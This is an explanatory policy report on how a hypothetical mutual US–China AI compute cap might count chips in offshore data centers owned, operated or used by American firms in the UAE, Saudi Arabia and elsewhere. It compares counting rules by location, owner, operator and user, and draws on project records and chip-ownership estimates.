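# Whether US firms' data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere abroad would count under a mutual US–China compute cap

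## What a mutual compute cap would limit, and why offshore data centers raise a question

Under a mutual compute cap, the United States and China would each accept a limit on compute, the capacity of AI chips to perform the calculations that train and run AI models. The two limits could be equal or unequal. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to such a cap, so the question of what it would count is hypothetical.

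A limit on each country's compute needs a rule for assigning compute to countries, and national borders only partly settle the question. The American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest data center companies) and the AI developers who rent from them also use chips abroad, and since a round of deals in 2025 American firms have been building on a large scale in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An offshore data center is one outside the territory of the country whose firms own, operate or use it, and the host state is the country where it stands. If the cap excludes offshore data centers, American firms can keep growing abroad after they reach the limit at home. Counting them would raise the US total and extend the agreement to data centers in host states that may not have signed it.

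### How to measure compute

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. US export rules therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that became the common standard for comparison, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 16 bits, because it performs half as many operations per second at twice the bit length.

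Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's gives its H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 36,000 and each B200 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A hall with 100,000 B200s therefore has roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents by TPP is crude because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it runs large models better because it has more and faster memory. Negotiators would have to agree on one conversion table and stick to it.

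### Stock, training runs and use

A compute cap could limit any of three things. One is the stock of chips a country has on a given date, measured in H100-equivalents.

A cap could also limit the size of a training run, meaning the total number of operations that go into making one model. If 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A ceiling of 10^26 per run would forbid this in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, provided the agreement covered both places, and nobody would need to know how many other chips the developer's home country had. It would still permit any number of smaller runs at the same time.

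A cap could also limit what people do with the chips, for instance by allowing them to run existing models (inference) but not to train new ones. Inspectors would then need to see what happens inside each data center, but again they would not need to add up the compute across data centers.

A limit on the stock of chips therefore requires a national total and a rule for deciding which country's total each chip counts toward. A limit on training runs would require a similar rule only if it gave each country a yearly budget for all its runs together, because somebody would then have to add up the runs and assign each one to a country.

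Limits on training runs and use still require an inventory of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the US and China, combines thresholds on training compute with a program to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The program locates chips to make sure that no one is using them for a forbidden run, so a chip's location matters far more than whether it is "American".

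### The bargain: chip relief for limits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) dates the US restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China to October 2022, with a second round a year later. Beijing wants them loosened and asked for this in August 2025 as part of a trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Under the proposed bargain, Washington would offer chip relief, an easing of its export controls, and Beijing would accept limits on compute that Washington could verify.

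The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for rejecting a similar idea, a "chips for safety" deal in which the US would ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger AI safety measures. It notes that at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. A compute cap would be easier to check than a promise of better safety practice, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But China would keep the chips it had received even if it later abandoned the cap, which is a reason to ease the controls in stages rather than in advance.

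American policymakers have tended to think about limiting China's compute alone, rather than both countries'. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) suggested that the US keep China's aggregate compute to no more than 10% of the US total. China's total would include both the chips it makes and the chips foreigners sell into China, and officials would consider that total when granting or refusing export licenses. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* also favors a fixed American advantage, but would maintain it by tying the quality of exported chips to the best that China makes for itself and capping their quantity.

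Both plans appeal mainly because they don't need Beijing's consent, but export licenses can limit only the imported part of China's total. If Chinese-made chips alone took the country past 10%, Washington could do no more than end its own sales. Limiting those chips would require China's agreement and probably its help with inspections, and Beijing seems unlikely to give either unless American compute is limited too. That is the case for a mutual cap, which also appeals to people who worry about the pace of AI development itself because it would slow both countries.

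The offshore question also arises under the committee's 10% limit, even though that plan binds only China, because China's allowance depends on which American chips are counted. Suppose, with invented round figures, that American firms had 10 million H100-equivalents at home and 2 million abroad. China's allowance would be 1 million without the offshore chips and 1.2 million with them. Counting offshore compute therefore gives China more room under a ratio, whereas it gives American firms less room under a fixed ceiling.

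Some critics reject an arms-control approach to AI altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" logic to AI, which it regards as a general-purpose capability resting on industrial inputs. It adds that China is behind in models and hardware and gains if everyone else slows down. The first objection is stronger against a cap on AI models than against one on chips, because compute is one of the inputs the institute lists and can be counted. Whether China would gain depends on the limits in the deal and on how well each side could check the other. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also oppose an arms-control-style deal. They want the two governments to exchange technical practices and to keep export controls out of the negotiations.

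It is also unclear how much Beijing now values chip relief. AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under license, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own. If he is right, relief on the H200 would win few concessions, and Beijing would presumably hold out for something better.

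### Four counting rules

The clause of a cap that says which compute goes to which country's account is its counting rule. There are four basic candidates.

- Counting by location charges compute to the country where the chips stand.
- Counting by owner charges it to the country where the chip owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A subsidiary with an Abu Dhabi address and a parent in Seattle is American under this rule.
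- Counting by operator charges it to the home country of the company that runs the data center or its cloud service.
- Counting by user charges it to the home country of the company whose work runs on the chips.

A data center in Virginia that an American company owns, runs and uses is American by all four criteria. Suppose instead that a hall in Abu Dhabi holds 200,000 H100-equivalents. An Emirati firm owns the building and the chips, an American firm runs the hall, and an American AI developer rents it. The hall is then Emirati by location and owner but American by operator and user. Small changes in the contracts alter the result again, as the second and third rows show.

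| The hall in Abu Dhabi | By location | By owner | By operator | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati owner, American operator, American user | UAE | UAE | US | US |
| American owner, American operator, American user | UAE | US | US | US |
| Japanese owner, American operator, Chinese user | UAE | Japan | US | China |

In a cap that binds only the United States and China, "UAE" in this table means that nobody's limit applies. The 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first row would either fill part of the American allowance or vanish from the accounts altogether, with the same chips doing the same work for the same developer. The third row is a reminder that the rule cuts both ways, since Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. (The Commerce Department moved to restrict that practice in November 2026.)

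Each counting rule would require an inspector to find out something different. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three tasks: verifying where chips are, who acquires or accesses them, and what they are used for. Counting by location requires the first. Counting by user requires the second, and the answer can change whenever a lease ends, so 200,000 H100-equivalents might count as American in March and French in April. The agreement would also have to say who counts as the user. If an American developer rents a data hall to run a chatbot for customers in India, the user is presumably the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners or data center operators report the chips they own and where those chips are, with an update at every sale. This would provide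 much of the information needed to count by location or by owner, but someone would still have to trace each owner to its ultimate parent, and records of owners and locations would not show who rents the chips.

Negotiators could also combine rules, or add a non-circumvention clause, which is a promise not to evade the limits through other states or by other means. Even with such a clause, the parties would have to decide whether the Abu Dhabi hall counts, because otherwise nobody could say whether building it is evasion.

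### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 and have discussed AI, but they have not agreed on any limit to compute. Their first meeting, in Beijing on May 14 and 15, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). It did lead to a proposed dialogue on AI risks.

The Washington summit in September formalized that dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The fact sheet does not define an incident. Beijing confirmed the channel in its own statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new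 AI safety channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was not talking about a compute cap in particular, but a cap with foreign inspectors in American data centers would be hard to reconcile with that position.

In Shenzhen, on November 19, the two leaders agreed that it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" of the phrase (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. At the end of the month, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had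 explained how that would work.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on what China may buy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known topics for that meeting are tariffs and the trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs until January 10, 2027.

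## Project records: what US firms are building in the Gulf and elsewhere

Most of the Gulf compute that a counting rule would have to assign does not exist yet. The UAE has announced 5 gigawatts of AI data centers, and the Saudi company Humain has announced more than 6. In mid-November 2026, the best-known project, Stargate UAE, still had no working capacity on record. A cap on the stock of chips would apply only to installed chips, but negotiators would also consider planned ones, so it matters whether a figure describes installed or planned capacity. Licensed capacity, which falls between the two, consists of the chips that the US Commerce Department has allowed companies to ship to a particular buyer.

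Developers give the size of a data center in watts, which is only a rough guide to its compute. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, equates a gigawatt with roughly 500,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the newer GB300. But the amount of compute a watt can support rises every year. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a project record from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 megawatts and 2.02 million for the full gigawatt. That is about 1,300 per megawatt in the first phase and 2,200 in the rest, where Epoch AI assumes newer chips.

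### The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus" on a 10-square-mile site. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus and several American companies help operate it. The compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

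The buildings would be Emirati and the users mostly American, but it is only partly known who would own the chips. Reuters reported that week, in a story carried by the Malay Mail, that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that wanted data centers in the UAE. The report relied on two unnamed sources, who warned that the terms could still change. The negotiators had not yet defined an "advanced" chip.

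Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* puts the campus's maximum capacity at 2.5 million B200s. Imports at that rate would reach the same number of chips in five years. Under the draft's terms, American companies would own 2 million of them and G42 would own 500,000, so if chips were counted by owner, four-fifths of a full campus would count as American.

Just Security cautioned that nobody had explained how the American companies would divide their share, or what part G42 would play in managing chips it did not own. It also raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their portions. The whole campus would then count as Emirati if compute were assigned by owner.

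Power constraints may keep the campus smaller than planned. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could draw the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

The deal also covers data centers in the United States, which complicates the count. Under the draft, G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that the UAE would fund American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The UAE reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

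If an Emirati company owned the chips in those American facilities, counting by owner would exclude them from the US total, while including the chips that American companies own in the Gulf. The number excluded would depend on the form of the investment. The Emirati fund MGX, for example, is one of several investors in Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, but a minority stake of that kind doesn't make the chips Emirati.

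### Stargate UAE

The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026), while Epoch AI puts it at $37.9 billion. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators. The industry directory Data Center Map lists only OpenAI as the operator of the first two buildings.

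Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE and G42 as the "likely" owner of its chips. If that is right, the site is Emirati by location and owner but American by operator and user, like the hypothetical data hall in the first section. At full size, it would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, and whether they counted as American would depend on which of these criteria the cap used.

A gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 Blackwell chips, or somewhat fewer of a later type that uses more power. G42's fifth of the draft allowance would have given it only 300,000 by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be running in January 2028. Either the draft allowance no longer limits G42 or one of the American partners will own part of the cluster. Epoch AI allows for the second possibility, writing that "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 chips a year.

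OpenAI's ownership is also becoming more international. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Minority shareholders would not move the company's headquarters, so OpenAI would remain an American user.

It is unclear from public sources whether the first 200 megawatts have started up. Data Center Map gave the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the phase as expected within the year. Epoch AI's record, updated on November 18, lists current capacity as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December 1. But its most recent satellite image is from November 16, 2025, before the war with Iran, and shows two partly complete buildings and no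 clear sign of others. Epoch AI based its projection on that image, comparing the buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's own sites

Before the campus deal, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in a partnership under which G42 builds data centers, Transformer reported. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that the Commerce Department had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. An A100 has a little under a third of the TPP of an H100, so the two amounts together come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Epoch AI projects for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Also in November, Microsoft and G42 announced a 200-megawatt expansion through Khazna, G42's data center company, with the first capacity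 due before the end of 2026.

Microsoft's chips in the UAE would count as Emirati if chips were counted by location, and as American if they were counted by owner or operator. Counting by user would divide them among several countries, because Microsoft runs a public cloud on which an Emirati ministry, an Indian software company and an American AI developer may all rent chips in the same building in the same week. Stargate UAE has one main user that an inspector could identify, but a cloud region's customers change constantly, and its operator will not want to show Chinese inspectors the customer list.

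Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services, has data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. They are ordinary cloud sites, and Amazon does not publish how many AI chips they contain. Anyone applying a cap on the stock of AI chips would first have to separate those chips from the general-purpose servers around them.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

Chip export permissions have changed faster than the construction sites have. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in detail. By the Middle East Institute's conversion, 35,000 chips require about 70 megawatts of capacity. G42's authorization would have been enough for roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first phase, or a little over 1% of the planned campus.

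In July 2026 Washington went much further with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a final rule in the Federal Register from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The rule has been in force since July 10. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision as a reward for Emirati help in the war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

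The rule keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of approved recipients. Eight companies headquartered in the United States are on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their subsidiaries also qualify, as do Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42. The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list, and separate controls on Chinese-headquartered companies still apply.

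Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says other companies can ask to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days. MGX is not on the list, but the bureau intends to look favorably on its licence applications.

The rule ended a system of individual licences for Microsoft and OpenAI that could take months, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It also made licensed capacity much harder to measure. The rule sets no ceiling for approved companies and contains no number of chips, neither the 500,000 in the draft agreement nor any other. The bureau expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year, each of which would have recorded a planned shipment. Negotiators can therefore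 no longer add up the licences to find out how much American compute the UAE may receive.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. If they don't, they can apply to keep it. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. A new headquarters or a new American parent might be enough, or the bureau might expect them to reincorporate.

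If the cap counts chips by owner and G42 owns those in Stargate UAE, moving G42's headquarters to the United States would shift up to 2 million H100-equivalents from the Emirati total to the American one, even if the chips stayed in place. In July, G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Selling some shares would probably not have the same effect, since the American private equity firm Silver Lake already holds a stake, alongside the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and the ruling family, and G42 remains Emirati.

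### Humain and its American partners in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its plans in Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain launched in May 2025, around the time of Trump's visit to Riyadh. The accompanying US–Saudi deal gave the kingdom access to about 1 gigawatt of AI compute, according to Just Security, with a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

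The plans grew when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that November. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to work with Humain on a data center of up to 500 megawatts, which would be xAI's largest outside the United States. Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025) reports that Humain is also working with the chip designer AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco on up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and with Qualcomm on 200 megawatts. It also plans to install a total of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years. Those installed in the United States would be another case of foreign-owned chips on US soil.

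American companies have different roles in these projects. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design the chips, but none of the four counting rules counts a chip toward its designer's country. If one did, nearly all the advanced compute in the Gulf would count as American. xAI would be a user and perhaps also an owner or operator, but the companies have not made clear how those roles are divided. Amazon is closest to the traditional model, in which a hyperscaler runs its own cloud abroad. It has committed $5.3 billion to at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to Transformer.

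In August 2026, Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* reported that Together AI, which rents out compute, was setting up in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a week after Microsoft also became a Humain partner. Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says work is on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

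Humain's funding and chip authorizations are far behind its plans. Al-Eqtisadiah's sources expect it to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At the cost Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 65 megawatts, though Humain can presumably borrow several times as much. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorized in November 2025 would fill about 70 megawatts. The July 2026 rule covers only the UAE, so it did not raise the number of chips authorized.

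Local opposition to data centers in the United States is a reason to expect American AI developers to want data center space in the Gulf. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In another survey, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Together AI's chief executive said local cancellations and moratoriums were one cause of tight capacity in the United States.

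But according to another AGSI analysis, the leading American labs have already committed most of their training compute through 2027 in long-term contracts with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chip designer Broadcom, leaving only marginal training runs for Saudi Arabia to win. Its data centers would otherwise depend on customers in the region and on inference for businesses, where they compete with data centers in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. If compute were counted by user, data centers serving mainly regional customers would add little to the US total, whoever owned the chips.

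### What the Iran war changed

Iran's war with the US and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran soon fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

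Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the campus. Its six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country to replace the single site. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction. Facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains, which the UAE has in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

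The first phase, Stargate UAE, would continue at its current site with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's specifics. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, so the dispersal is likely but not settled.

The reported redesign would not change who owns or uses the chips, but it would make the records harder to keep. An inspector at a single fenced campus could start from one list of buildings. In a network, each site might have a different mix of owners, operators and tenants, and some sites might be underground and hard to see by satellite. Military facilities add another problem, since the UAE would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a mountain that holds its defense data. The strikes also raise a minor technical issue for a stock cap, because the parties would have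 to decide whether chips in a damaged data center still count while nobody can use them, and when their replacements start to count.

### The Gulf projects in December 2026

The first table separates announced, licensed and operating capacity. Cells marked "Not public" have no clear public figure. The rows can't be added up because they overlap. Stargate UAE is part of the campus, and Humain's total of more than 6 gigawatts probably includes its joint projects.

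| Project | Host state | Announced | Licensed | Operating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | UAE | 5 GW | No published ceiling for approved companies | None confirmed | First phase under construction; plan for the rest under revision |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | 1 GW | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no published ceiling since July 2026 | None confirmed | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
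| Microsoft's sites | UAE | 200 MW expansion | About 26,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025; no published ceiling since July 2026 | Not public | Older sites in use in late 2025; expansion due to start by the end of 2026 |
| Amazon's sites | UAE and Bahrain | Not public | No published ceiling in the UAE; not public for Bahrain | Not public | Three data centers damaged in March 2026; service still disrupted in September |
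| Humain, all projects | Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | 35,000 GB300s | Not public | On schedule, according to Humain; seeking investors |
| Humain and xAI | Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW | Not public | Not public | Agreed in November 2025 |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Saudi Arabia | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Not public | Not public | Announced in November 2025 |
| Humain and Qualcomm | Saudi Arabia | 200 MW | Not public | Not public | Announced in November 2025 |
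| Amazon's Saudi sites | Saudi Arabia | At least three data centers; power not public | Not public | Not public | Amazon has committed $5.3 billion |

The second table lists the facts on which the counting rules turn.

| Project | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Rest of the campus | G42 | Not public; four-fifths American under the 2025 draft | American companies with G42 | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
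| Microsoft's UAE sites | Khazna for the expansion; otherwise not public | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Amazon's Gulf sites | Not public | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers |
| Humain and xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | xAI |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Humain and Qualcomm | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

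In the largest projects, the least is known publicly about who will own the chips. Companies announce their partners, the planned megawatts and sometimes the first customer, but seldom whose balance sheet the chips will be on. Ownership plans may also change late in a project, when lenders have a say in them.

### Other regions

The Gulf plans stand out because most large AI data centers already in operation are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 large sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest are all in the United States. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and draws 1,246 megawatts. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would add a little over 1% to the combined total, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would add nearly a third.

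The sites abroad that Epoch AI picks out are DayOne's data centers at Nusajaya and Kempas, in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne is a Singapore company that grew out of the international business of GDS, a Chinese data center operator. It provides halls for tenants, who may bring their own chips. If compute is counted by owner or by user, one hall in Johor could therefore count toward the US total and a neighboring hall toward China's.

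India is an easier case. In October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, costing about $15 billion over five years. Its partners are the Indian companies Adani and Airtel. Google normally owns and runs the chips in its cloud, and designs many of them. If it does so here, everything will be American except the location and the customers who rent the machines.

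Some of the largest projects in Europe have American chips but no obvious American owner. The Emirati investor MGX and the French AI developer Mistral plan a 1.4-gigawatt data center in France, according to Just Security. It would therefore fall outside a US–China cap under all four rules, unless an American or Chinese company operated it or rented space there.

Stargate Norway, a smaller project that OpenAI announced in July 2025, shows how joint ownership could complicate a cap that counts data centers by owner. The plan was for 230 megawatts near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as a customer. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were each to own half of the joint venture that would own the site, leaving it with no single ultimate parent. A US–China cap could ignore this problem in Narvik because neither parent is American or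 Chinese, but it could not do so for a half-American venture in the Gulf.

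## Ownership data: how the totals change with the counting rule

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. American companies owned roughly 15.7 million of these, and Chinese companies had bought a little over 1 million through official channels. Estimates of who owns AI chips are now fairly good, and estimates of who uses them are rougher but usable. But the public datasets don't show how many American-owned chips are outside the United States, which is the figure negotiators would most need to decide whether offshore compute counts.

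### Who owns the chips

The most complete ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue reports and average prices. It then divides them among owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending.

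Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPU chips. Chinese buyers combined held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American companies.

Seventy-one percent of 20 million is 14.2 million. Three other American owners are big enough to add separately: CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips (about 850,000 H100-equivalents), xAI (550,000) and Tesla (120,000, by its own account). They bring the total to 15.7 million. Once China's 1.1 million is also subtracted from the 20 million, about 3.2 million remain in the category that Epoch AI labels "Other". Some of these chips belong to smaller American cloud companies, and others to what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, meaning national projects outside the United States. Sovereign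 AI supplied 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources. No Gulf state was among them, which fits the project records showing that most Gulf compute was still only planned.

Epoch AI informally assigns chips to whichever company seems to control them. For example, it credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it. That is reasonable for research, but a treaty would need a stricter definition of ownership. If the investors were foreign, crediting every chip to the controlling company could shift hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents from one country's total to another's.

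The 20 million also includes chips that were not yet running, because chip designers record a sale when they deliver to a server maker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The totals below count chips sold, so they would be a quarter to two-thirds too high for a cap that counted only installed chips.

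### Where the chips stand

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 large AI computing clusters from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative. It includes few of Google's TPUs because Google publishes little about them. Those chips make up about a fifth of the world total, according to later figures from Epoch AI.

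The estimate that China has 15% of the world's AI compute looks too high for the end of 2025. It would mean 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what Epoch AI attributes to official Chinese purchases. Smuggled chips explain some of the gap. The estimate's age probably explains more, since the world's stock tripled in 2025 and most of the new chips went to American companies.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, gives a lower figure for the US share, estimating that 54% of hyperscale data center capacity was in the United States in 2025. That capacity includes ordinary cloud servers, which companies spread around the world to be near their customers, so the US share of AI chips is probably higher.

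If the limits are 54% and 75%, between 10.8 million and 15 million H100-equivalents were in the United States. Subtracting those numbers from the 15.7 million that American companies owned leaves between 0.7 million and 4.9 million abroad, or 4% to 31% of American holdings. This estimate assumes that foreigners own few chips in the United States, and it mixes datasets with different dates and coverage. The lower half of the range seems likelier for AI chips, because the largest AI data centers on record are all in the United States. But a cap that ignored offshore compute could still leave out as much as 31% of American-owned compute, even before the Gulf campuses open.

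### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Operators are better documented than chip locations, thanks to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which covers 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries. The researchers asked the search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand and searched further where it found nothing. Few projects publish chip numbers, so the study uses investment value as a stand-in for compute.

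American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, those run by American companies accounted for 56% of the value. Projects run by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, and only 1% outside China.

Another 36% of the value has no identified operator. Many of these projects were still plans, and developers often announce a site and a budget before they name the operator. The American share would stay at 48% if American companies ran none of these projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75%.

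The sample has other weaknesses for this purpose. A search for "sovereign" projects will tend to find those that governments promote and miss ordinary commercial sites. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals, and the version that Richardson and colleagues published in July 2026 does not update the 48% figure.

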